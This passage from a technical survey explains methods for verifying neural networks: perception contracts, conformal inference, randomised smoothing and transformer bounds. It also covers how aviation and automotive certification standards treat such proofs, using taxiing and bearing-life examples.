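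The taxiing numbers suggest that it would be difficult. The best world model is off by 0.032 per pixel, and Julian and colleagues steered the aircraft off the taxiway with changes of only 0.028 per pixel. The comparison is inexact because they used a different steering rule and chose their changes to do as much harm as possible. An image model's errors aren't chosen that way, but a proof still has to allow for the worst case.

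A second reply is to stop modelling pictures and put a limit on the network's errors. A perception contract states, for each true state, which estimates the network may return. Engineers prove that the system is safe with any estimate the contract allows, and check separately that the network keeps to it. TaxiNet's steering rule shows what such a contract might look like. Suppose the network always overestimates p by e1 metres and θ by e2 degrees. The aircraft stops turning only when

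0.74(p + e1) + 0.44(θ + e2) = 0

and it stops drifting sideways only when θ = 0. It therefore settles e1 + 0.59 · e2 metres off centre. To stay within Boeing's 1.5 m, a contract could allow errors of 0.5 m and 1.5 degrees, which add up to about 1.4 m. The 24-layer network misses by 1.2 m and 7.9 degrees on average. Constant errors of that size would leave the aircraft 5.9 m off centre under this rule.

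The contract makes the proof about the system rigorous, but the claim that the network meets it still rests on data. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that researchers have built contracts for lane keeping and automated landing but check the network's conformance only on recorded inputs and outputs. The limit can vary across the state space. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) computes a separate limit for each region, so that poor estimates in one region do not loosen the limits in the others.

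A contract that fits one airport may fail at another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, by Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), measures how well a verified model fits a new environment. They describe perception by ranges of error probabilities, prove a minimum chance of safety for everything within those ranges, and then use fresh data to compute how likely the new environment is to fall within them. They tested this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. They summarize the fit by its median over all states, since the worst state often has too little data. The median can be good even when the fit is poor in up to half of the states, which might include the dangerous ones.

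The third approach is to check the network while it runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from TaxiNet's inner neurons to predict when an estimate will be off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. Of the 11,108 pictures, 82.1% passed this check. Counting only those pictures lowered the share of right-hand headings that the network read as left from 10.7% to 4.8%. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also adds a safeguard to a simulated taxiing task, and uses recorded pictures to calibrate how much the system should rely on the network.

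When a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops trying after ten failures in a row. If failures were independent, that would happen about 3 times in 100 million. But if a shadow causes the failure, the next picture will probably contain the same shadow, so ten failures in a row will be far more common. When the system stops trying, a taxiing aircraft can slow down and alert an operator. An aircraft about to land cannot stop, so it would need a second way to find the runway or a pilot ready to take over.

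## Guarantees for networks too large to verify exactly

Păsăreanu and colleagues based their calculations on the error rates of Boeing's taxiing network instead of analysing the network itself. This approach works for any network that a computer can run, but it gives a statement about probability rather than a proof about every input.

### What 10,000 clean samples establish

Suppose engineers draw 10,000 independent random inputs from the allowed set, run the network on each and see no failure. If the network fails with probability p on such inputs, the chance of a clean run is

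(1 − p)^10,000

A network that fails on at least 0.069% of inputs would pass the test with probability at most about 0.001, so the engineers can state with 99.9% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.07%. In general, if n samples produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure probability is about ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ.

The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, and it can be applied without seeing the weights. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) rely on this in *Towards Robust LLMs* to estimate the robustness of language models without access to their parameters.

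The number of samples becomes a problem when failures must be very rare. A limit of one in a million takes about 6.9 million samples without a failure. Engineers also have to fix the number in advance, because anyone who keeps drawing new batches until one has no failures can eventually pass an unreliable network. The limit holds only for the distribution they sampled. If they added uniform noise to pictures taken in sunshine, it doesn't cover pictures taken in rain or noise with a different distribution.

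### Conformal inference

Plain sampling answers a yes/no question. Conformal inference uses the same kind of data to compute a region that contains most of the network's outputs:

1. Choose a probability distribution over the allowed inputs and draw m inputs from it, called the calibration set.
2. Run the network on each input and compute a score, such as the distance between its output and a reference output.
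3. Sort the scores and use the ℓ-th smallest as the limit.

A new input from the same distribution then stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − ε. That probability is the coverage. The calibration set might be unlucky, so the statement also has a confidence level, which for ℓ = m − 1 is

1 − (1 − ε)^m − m · ε · (1 − ε)^(m−1)

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses m = 8,000 and ε = 0.001, which gives 99.9% coverage with 99.7% confidence. Using the largest score as the limit (ℓ = m) removes the last term and leaves the bound for plain sampling.

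For gaps of 29 to 31 m and closing speeds of 9 to 11 m/s, the toy braking network's command lies between 3.4 and 4.6 m/s². Suppose such a region is computed from 8,000 uniformly drawn readings, with the second-largest distance of a sampled command from 4 as the limit. It would typically span about 3.41 to 4.59 m/s², which is nearly the whole range but leaves out the weakest braking, at a gap of 31 m and a closing speed of 9 m/s.

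Hashemi and colleagues apply the method to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. If each pixel were certified separately with a failure probability of 0.1%, the failure probabilities for a picture of 691,200 pixels would add up to 691, which gives no guarantee for the picture as a whole. Using one score for all outputs avoids this problem, but the resulting box is loose when there are millions of outputs.

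To tighten it, they run the network on up to 4,000 further samples, compress the outputs to the directions in which they vary most, and build the smallest convex shape that contains the compressed outputs. They then replace each new output with the nearest point in the shape, so conformal inference only has to bound the difference between the two. The final region is the shape enlarged by that bound. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest possible score of its original class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

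| Images | Parameters | Input values | Coverage | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 99.9% | 5.6 minutes |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 99.9% | 9.8 minutes |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 2.1 million | 99.9% | 18.3 minutes |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 6.3 million | 99% | 3.5 minutes, with the simpler box |

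Running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process an image. It barely changes with the size of the perturbation, whereas an exact verifier slows down as the input set grows. An earlier version of the method trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one and verified the small network with NNV. That version ran out of time or memory on these larger perturbations.

Tumlin and colleagues have built conformal inference into NNV3 for networks that have too many unstable neurons for its sound methods to handle. This mode gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. Hashemi and colleagues call one of their perturbations a "darkening adversary", but it darkens bright pixels by random amounts, whereas an actual adversary would choose the amounts.

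### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on samples, but its guarantee covers every small change to the input. It achieves this by replacing the original network with a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the method its standard form in 2019. If the top class wins with probability at least pA under the noise, and every other class has probability at most pB, then the smoothed answer stays the same for every change of Euclidean length less than

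R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The formula holds because moving the input by a distance r only shifts its noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the top class from the rest. The shift then lowers the top class's probability from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). This is the formula for the case pB = 1 − pA.

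In practice, pA has to be estimated from noisy copies. If all 10,000 copies get the same answer, pA is above 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, so R is about 3.2σ. If the same happens with 1,000 copies, R is about 2.5σ, and with 100,000 it is about 3.8σ. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify.

When σ = 0.25, 3.2σ is 0.8 on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. If every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph changes equally, each can change by about 3.7 brightness levels out of 255. In an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, each can change by only half a level.

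The guarantee applies only to the smoothed network. The original may still change its answer after a tiny perturbation, so engineers have to deploy the smoothed version and run the network many times for each decision. At 10,000 runs per decision, a braking controller that decides 20 times a second would need 200,000 runs a second.

Current research extends smoothing to models that generate text. These models' answers are not classes, so in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues add an "oracle" classifier that sorts the answers into classes, and assume a limit on its error rate. They derive that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough with little loss, and test the certificates against recent jailbreak-style attacks. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts smoothing to mixture-of-experts language models, which route each token (a word or piece of a word) through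 only some of their parts.

### Deterministic bounds for language models

Verifiers bound the model's outputs over a set of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, because even short texts are too numerous to check one by one. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens.

Attention makes this difficult for transformers. Each token takes a weighted average of information from the others, using positive weights that add up to 1, but ordinary bounds don't take the sum into account. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. If each range is considered separately, the first two weights could both be 0.5. But the three lowest values already add up to 1, so they are the only possible combination, and the first weight is always 0.2 larger than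 the second.

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) introduced an earlier method, DeepT, which used a form of zonotope. DeepT was the first method to certify transformers on long texts in which any word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. More recent papers tighten the bounds on attention, including *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026).

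Zhang and colleagues study much larger models, including two versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The smaller one has 124 million parameters, over 1,600 times as many as the vision transformers in VNN-COMP. They allow every number in every token's embedding to change by up to ε.

| Model | ε | Property | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.002 | The sentiment label stays the same | 95% |
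| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 0.002 | The predicted next token stays ahead of the 19 runners-up | 45 of 50 inputs |
| GPT-2 small | 0.002 | It stays ahead of all 50,256 other tokens | 20 of 50 inputs |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | 0.0005 | Attention in the second layer keeps its main target | 41.1% |

These sets are too small to contain any other sentence that a user could type. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different token. The inputs in the attention tests were also short, at eight tokens.

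The results for whole models are not strict proofs either. The method replaces most of the network with a linear approximation around the input and has to bound the error, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that error from samples and, for GPT-2, double the estimate. They chose these safety factors by comparing the certificates with the results of attacks on borderline cases. In 450 tests with these factors, attacks refuted none of the certificates, which supports the choice but does not prove it correct.

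Their bounds for the first layer do not need this estimate. At ε = 0.0005, they distinguished two attention heads that earlier research had identified as detectors of repeated words. One head provably kept its main target on all 60 test sentences, while the other did so on only one.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use sets that correspond to changes of wording. For each token, they take the smallest convex set that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms. Like the boxes around paraphrases in the text-filter benchmark, these sets also contain points that match no text. They write that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, so they verify layers individually. At each layer, they build a new set from the values that altered sentences produce there.

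The property being verified is how closely a simpler, more readable network imitates one layer of the model. For one imitation of GPT-2's layer 1, the proven error is below 1, about as large as the changes that the altered sentences cause in the model itself. The error was larger in later layers, and attacks confirmed this, so loose bounds were not the only cause.

They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. No verifier, however fast, could prove that the predictions for those sentences are robust to synonyms. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because a different wording can call for a different next word.

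Longer texts can also be harder to certify, depending on the architecture. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests document classifiers that read one token at a time and carry a memory forward, varying only one token's embedding. For two older designs, GRU and LSTM, the change that interval bounds could certify shrank at least a thousandfold when the token was 128 positions from the end instead of next to it. For Mamba and a similar design, it did not collapse. Their memory cells follow rules like "new value = 0.9 × old value + input". Interval arithmetic loses no precision on these rules because, apart from the input, each cell depends only on its own past.

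### What each kind of statement rules out

| Method | Statement |
|---|---|
| Sound verifier | For all x in the set, the property holds |
| Calculation from known error rates | For x drawn from D, the property holds with probability at least 1 − ε |
| Sampling or conformal inference | With confidence 1 − δ, for x drawn from D, the property holds with probability at least 1 − ε |
| Randomised smoothing | With confidence 1 − δ, for all x within R, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer |

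A statement about all inputs implies the probabilistic ones for every distribution D on the set. A probabilistic statement does not imply the one about all inputs, even when ε is very small. For example, for a digit image with 784 pixels, a region of bad inputs that spans half of each pixel's allowed range fills only 2^−784 of the set, or about one part in 10^236, so random sampling will almost certainly miss it.

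The confidence level describes the certification procedure rather than any individual network. If an engineer certifies 1,000 networks at 99.9% confidence, about one of the certificates could be false.

### Attackers and average inputs

An attacker can choose inputs rather than draw them from D. Szegedy and colleagues' digit network withstood moderate random noise but not smaller targeted changes, so a sampling test with that noise would have given an excellent and valid result. At a failure rate of 0.07%, even an attacker who guesses at random needs only about 1,400 attempts on average. Randomised smoothing protects better against attackers because its guarantee covers every change within R.

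A guarantee about average inputs is appropriate when nobody chooses the inputs to cause harm, their distribution is known and stable, and an occasional failure is tolerable. Whether a 0.07% failure rate is tolerable depends on how often the system makes a decision. At one independent decision per second, there would be a failure every 24 minutes on average. If failures come in clusters, like those caused by the shadow in the taxiing example, a sample of separate pictures does not show how long each cluster lasts.

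A bound on how often a network fails under random noise can also be the only informative guarantee. Many large networks have a counterexample near almost every input, so a verifier would correctly refute robustness for all of them, without distinguishing a network that fails on one noisy scan in ten from one that fails on one in a million. A hospital can use this failure rate if it has measured its scanner's noise and repeats the test when it replaces the scanner. The operator of a text filter cannot rely on an average failure rate, because users may try hundreds of wordings to get past the filter.

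## What aviation and automotive certification asks for

An aviation authority must approve an aircraft's design in a process called certification. The maker must show how the design meets each requirement, and the authority must agree that the evidence, such as a proof or a measured failure rate, is good enough. Carmakers support their own safety claims with international standards.

### Proofs in ordinary aircraft software

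Aircraft certification already allows formal proof. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets stricter requirements the more harm a failure could cause, from level E (no effect on safety) up to level A (catastrophic). DO-333, a 2011 supplement, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if they can justify that the method is sound. They still have to run tests on the computer the aircraft will use.

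DO-178C also calls for engineers to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which nobody can do for the weights of a neural network. A new standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, is meant to close this gap, among others. Their slides on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explain that a person cannot directly understand the design that training produces or link it to what the function needs.

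### The ForMuLA study

In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, or ForMuLA. Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned steps that give confidence in a trained component. EASA draws these steps as a W. The first half covers preparing the data, then training and verifying the network, and the second covers building and verifying the program that will run in service.

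The study looked for places in this process where formal methods could help. According to EASA's project summary page, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, they can help check a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, with support from statistical methods. The study also used these techniques to assess the quality of the data. It recommends no particular tool and concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

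Stability and robustness are separate items on that list. In slides about the project, Collins Aerospace (2023) explains robustness as a system's response to inputs near the edge of its operational design domain, the range of conditions it is designed for. Local robustness is closer to stability, so a developer who proves local robustness may still need to give the authority evidence about unusual conditions.

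EASA used the results in MLEAP, a two-year project by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. According to EASA, the project aimed to find concrete ways to show compliance on representative data, generalisation to new inputs, and robustness. Its test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection during maintenance, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system.

### The remaining life of a bearing

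ForMuLA's own example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, so that mechanics can replace it when it wears out instead of on a fixed schedule. In 2022, Collins had proposed a VNN-COMP benchmark for the same kind of estimator. Ladner and colleagues describe three convolutional networks of different sizes, each of which reads sensor measurements from several successive moments and outputs one number. The benchmark has three kinds of property:

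- For robustness, between 2 and 16 of the inputs may change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate must stay within limits.
- For monotonicity, measurements shift in one direction by 5% to 20%, and the estimate must not move the wrong way.
- An if-then property gives a range for the inputs and requires the estimate to lie in an expected range.

The first two kinds apply around individual test points. The third covers a whole region, like the ACAS Xu rules.

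In 2026, seven tools each settled all 62 queries, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. CORA proved the same 45 but found no counterexamples. These proofs are better supported than most in the competition because the eight tools use different methods, including star sets, zonotopes and CROWN-style bounds. A single bug is therefore unlikely to explain all the verdicts. The results also show that the scaling problem EASA described in 2023 is not an obstacle for these particular networks.

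The 17 refutations are harder to interpret because Ladner and colleagues do not split the results by kind of property. A large change in many measurements may reflect real wear, in which case the estimate should change.

The requirements in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) apply to every possible input. To use existing tools efficiently, Kirov and colleagues checked them only locally, around points in the test data. Their method combines bounds on the network's output with a search for counterexamples by simulation. They left for future work the question of how well the local checks represent the global requirement.

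### Where the rules stood in late 2026

EASA's guidance is ahead of its rules. Its March 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent. Comments were due by 12 August.

EASA proposed its first rules for AI in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period ended in March and that EASA had not responded to the comments by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, said it would come in 2026, but it had not appeared by the time of Ryan's report. The US Federal Aviation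 Administration has started with individual applications and is leaving broader standards for later.

In September 2026, EASA presented a paper to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities summarising the evidence it expects (EASA, 2026). Applicants should define the boundaries of the operating domain and show that the system works reliably inside them, with evidence covering normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The paper lists robustness testing as part of this evidence and does not mention formal proof.

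The SAE and EUROCAE standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, was also unfinished when its developers last reported on it, in EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, after which the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, the month the report came out. EUROCAE plans supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, for mid-2027.

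The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes any function whose failure would be worse than "major" (level C). A camera-guided landing with no pilot to take over would be excluded, because a wrong answer could be fatal.

The draft applies to a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. A verifier reads only the network file, so a proof about the network would not cover processing steps such as rescaling, where the embedding gap arises.

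For cars, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must either withdraw or convert into another type of standard within six years. It extends two standards to AI: ISO 26262, on faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, on systems that work as designed but cannot cope with a situation. The developer must argue, with evidence, that the AI system is safe enough for its purpose.

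| Document | Robustness | Operating domain | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance and proposed rules | Evidence for normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions | The applicant declares its boundaries | Proposed as one way to comply; not required |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, 2025 slides | No fixed level; the focus is on performance thresholds and accepted errors | Requirements come from the level of the whole system | Not mentioned |
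| ISO/PAS 8800 | One of the properties that the safety argument may need to cover | Tied to the conditions in which the vehicle will drive | Possible evidence; not required |

ISO 26262 itself recommends formal verification of ordinary software units at its two highest safety levels, but developers may choose other methods.

An operating domain is useful to a verifier only if engineers can write it as limits on the network's inputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) gives a method for deriving the domain of a learned component and tests it on airborne collision avoidance. The resulting description was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use. For a camera, the domain would have to include conditions such as dusk and wet tarmac, which have no simple translation into limits on pixel values.

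### Qualifying the verifier

If engineers want to skip a test because a verifier returned UNSAT, the certification authority needs a reason to trust the verifier. In aviation, developers provide one through tool qualification, which means documenting that the tool is fit for its job. DO-178C requires qualification when developers use a tool to replace or automate a required step and do not check its output in some other way.

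EASA's September paper applies the same principle to AI-based tools. Verifiers are usually ordinary software, but the principle fits them well too. Since counterexamples are easy to check, a tool that only searches for them may need no qualification, as long as nobody treats its failure to find one as evidence that none exists. For UNSAT verdicts, developers could qualify the whole verifier, or have it produce a proof and qualify only the small program that checks the proof. They could also use a second verifier if it is independent of the first. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would not count as independent of each other, since the same faulty library once caused both to report false proofs.

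Aviation has five levels of tool qualification. A verification tool for level C software needs only the lowest, which mainly requires tests showing that the tool does what its users rely on it to do. If authorities keep this scale for machine learning, qualifying a verifier under the new standard could take fairly little work.

However, such tests may reveal little, since verifiers that skipped more than a third of their cases still passed the test by Zhou and colleagues. DO-333 requires a sound method, but this doesn't remove the risk, because a sound method can be implemented incorrectly.

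In the automotive standards, the effort depends on whether an error in the tool could let a dangerous fault through and how likely the developers are to notice the error. When a verifier's verdict replaces a test and nothing else checks that verdict, an error in the verifier could let a dangerous fault through, and the developers are unlikely to notice the error.

### From a failed bearing to a verdict

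The bearing estimator shows how a proof fits into a larger safety argument. Suppose mechanics replace a bearing as soon as its estimated remaining life falls to 30 flight hours. The bearing will not fail before they replace it if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining life by more than 30 hours.

No verifier can prove this directly, because the true remaining life is not part of the network. Engineers can instead split the error in two. Let L be the true remaining life, x̂ a recorded set of measurements and x the same measurements with sensor errors. Then

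f(x) − L = (f(x̂) − L) + (f(x) − f(x̂))

If tests show that the first part is at most 20 hours at every recorded point, and a verifier proves that sensor errors add at most 10, the total is at most 30. The numbers are invented, but a real argument would need the same steps:

| Step | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A bearing fails in flight because its estimated life was too long | Judgement about causes and severity |
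| System requirement | Mechanics replace the bearing when the estimate reaches 30 hours | Judgement that they will do so on time |
| Accuracy | The estimate is at most 20 hours too long at recorded points | Tests on bearings whose lifetime is known |
| Input set | Sensor errors are at most 5% | Measurements of the sensor |
| Network property | Such errors add at most 10 hours at each recorded point | Proof |
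| Total | The estimate is at most 30 hours too long near recorded points | Arithmetic |
| Coverage | The recorded points represent all bearings in service | Statistics and judgement |
| Running program | It gives the same outputs as the verified network | Tests |

Coverage is probably the weakest step. A bearing with contaminated lubricant might wear in a way that no bearing in the recorded data did, and then neither the accuracy tests nor the proof would apply to it.

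A SAT verdict would also be useful. If the verifier found that sensor errors can add 15 hours, the engineers could retrain the network, buy a more accurate sensor or replace bearings at 35 hours. If they chose the earlier replacement, they would also have to prove that sensor errors can't add more than 15 hours, because a worse counterexample might exist.

### Whether proofs can replace tests

Collins proposed formal methods as a means of compliance for several of EASA's objectives, and EASA has described them as an efficient one. DO-333 is a precedent for this use. The approach works in the bearing example, where the proof replaces tests of thousands of noisy copies of each recorded measurement and also covers the combinations those tests would have missed.

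Supporters can also point to how much testing it takes to show that failures are rare. Aviation authorities typically allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this with 99.9% confidence would take about 690,000 independent hours without a failure, by the sampling formula in the previous section. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion hours, which would take about 6.9 billion hours to show.

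A proof reduces this burden only as far as its input set covers the inputs that occur in service, so Boetius and Leue's objection to small neighbourhoods also applies to the bearing estimator. The SAE and EUROCAE slides instead treat machine learning safety as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable error. On that view, a proof for selected neighbourhoods can support a measured error rate but cannot replace it.

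The case for replacing tests with formal verification is therefore strongest for functions with few inputs and requirements that cover whole regions, like the if-then properties, and weakest for functions that process camera images. The wildfire detector falls in between. Its developers verified it over a few physical quantities, but an authority would still need tests to accept their model of the sensor.
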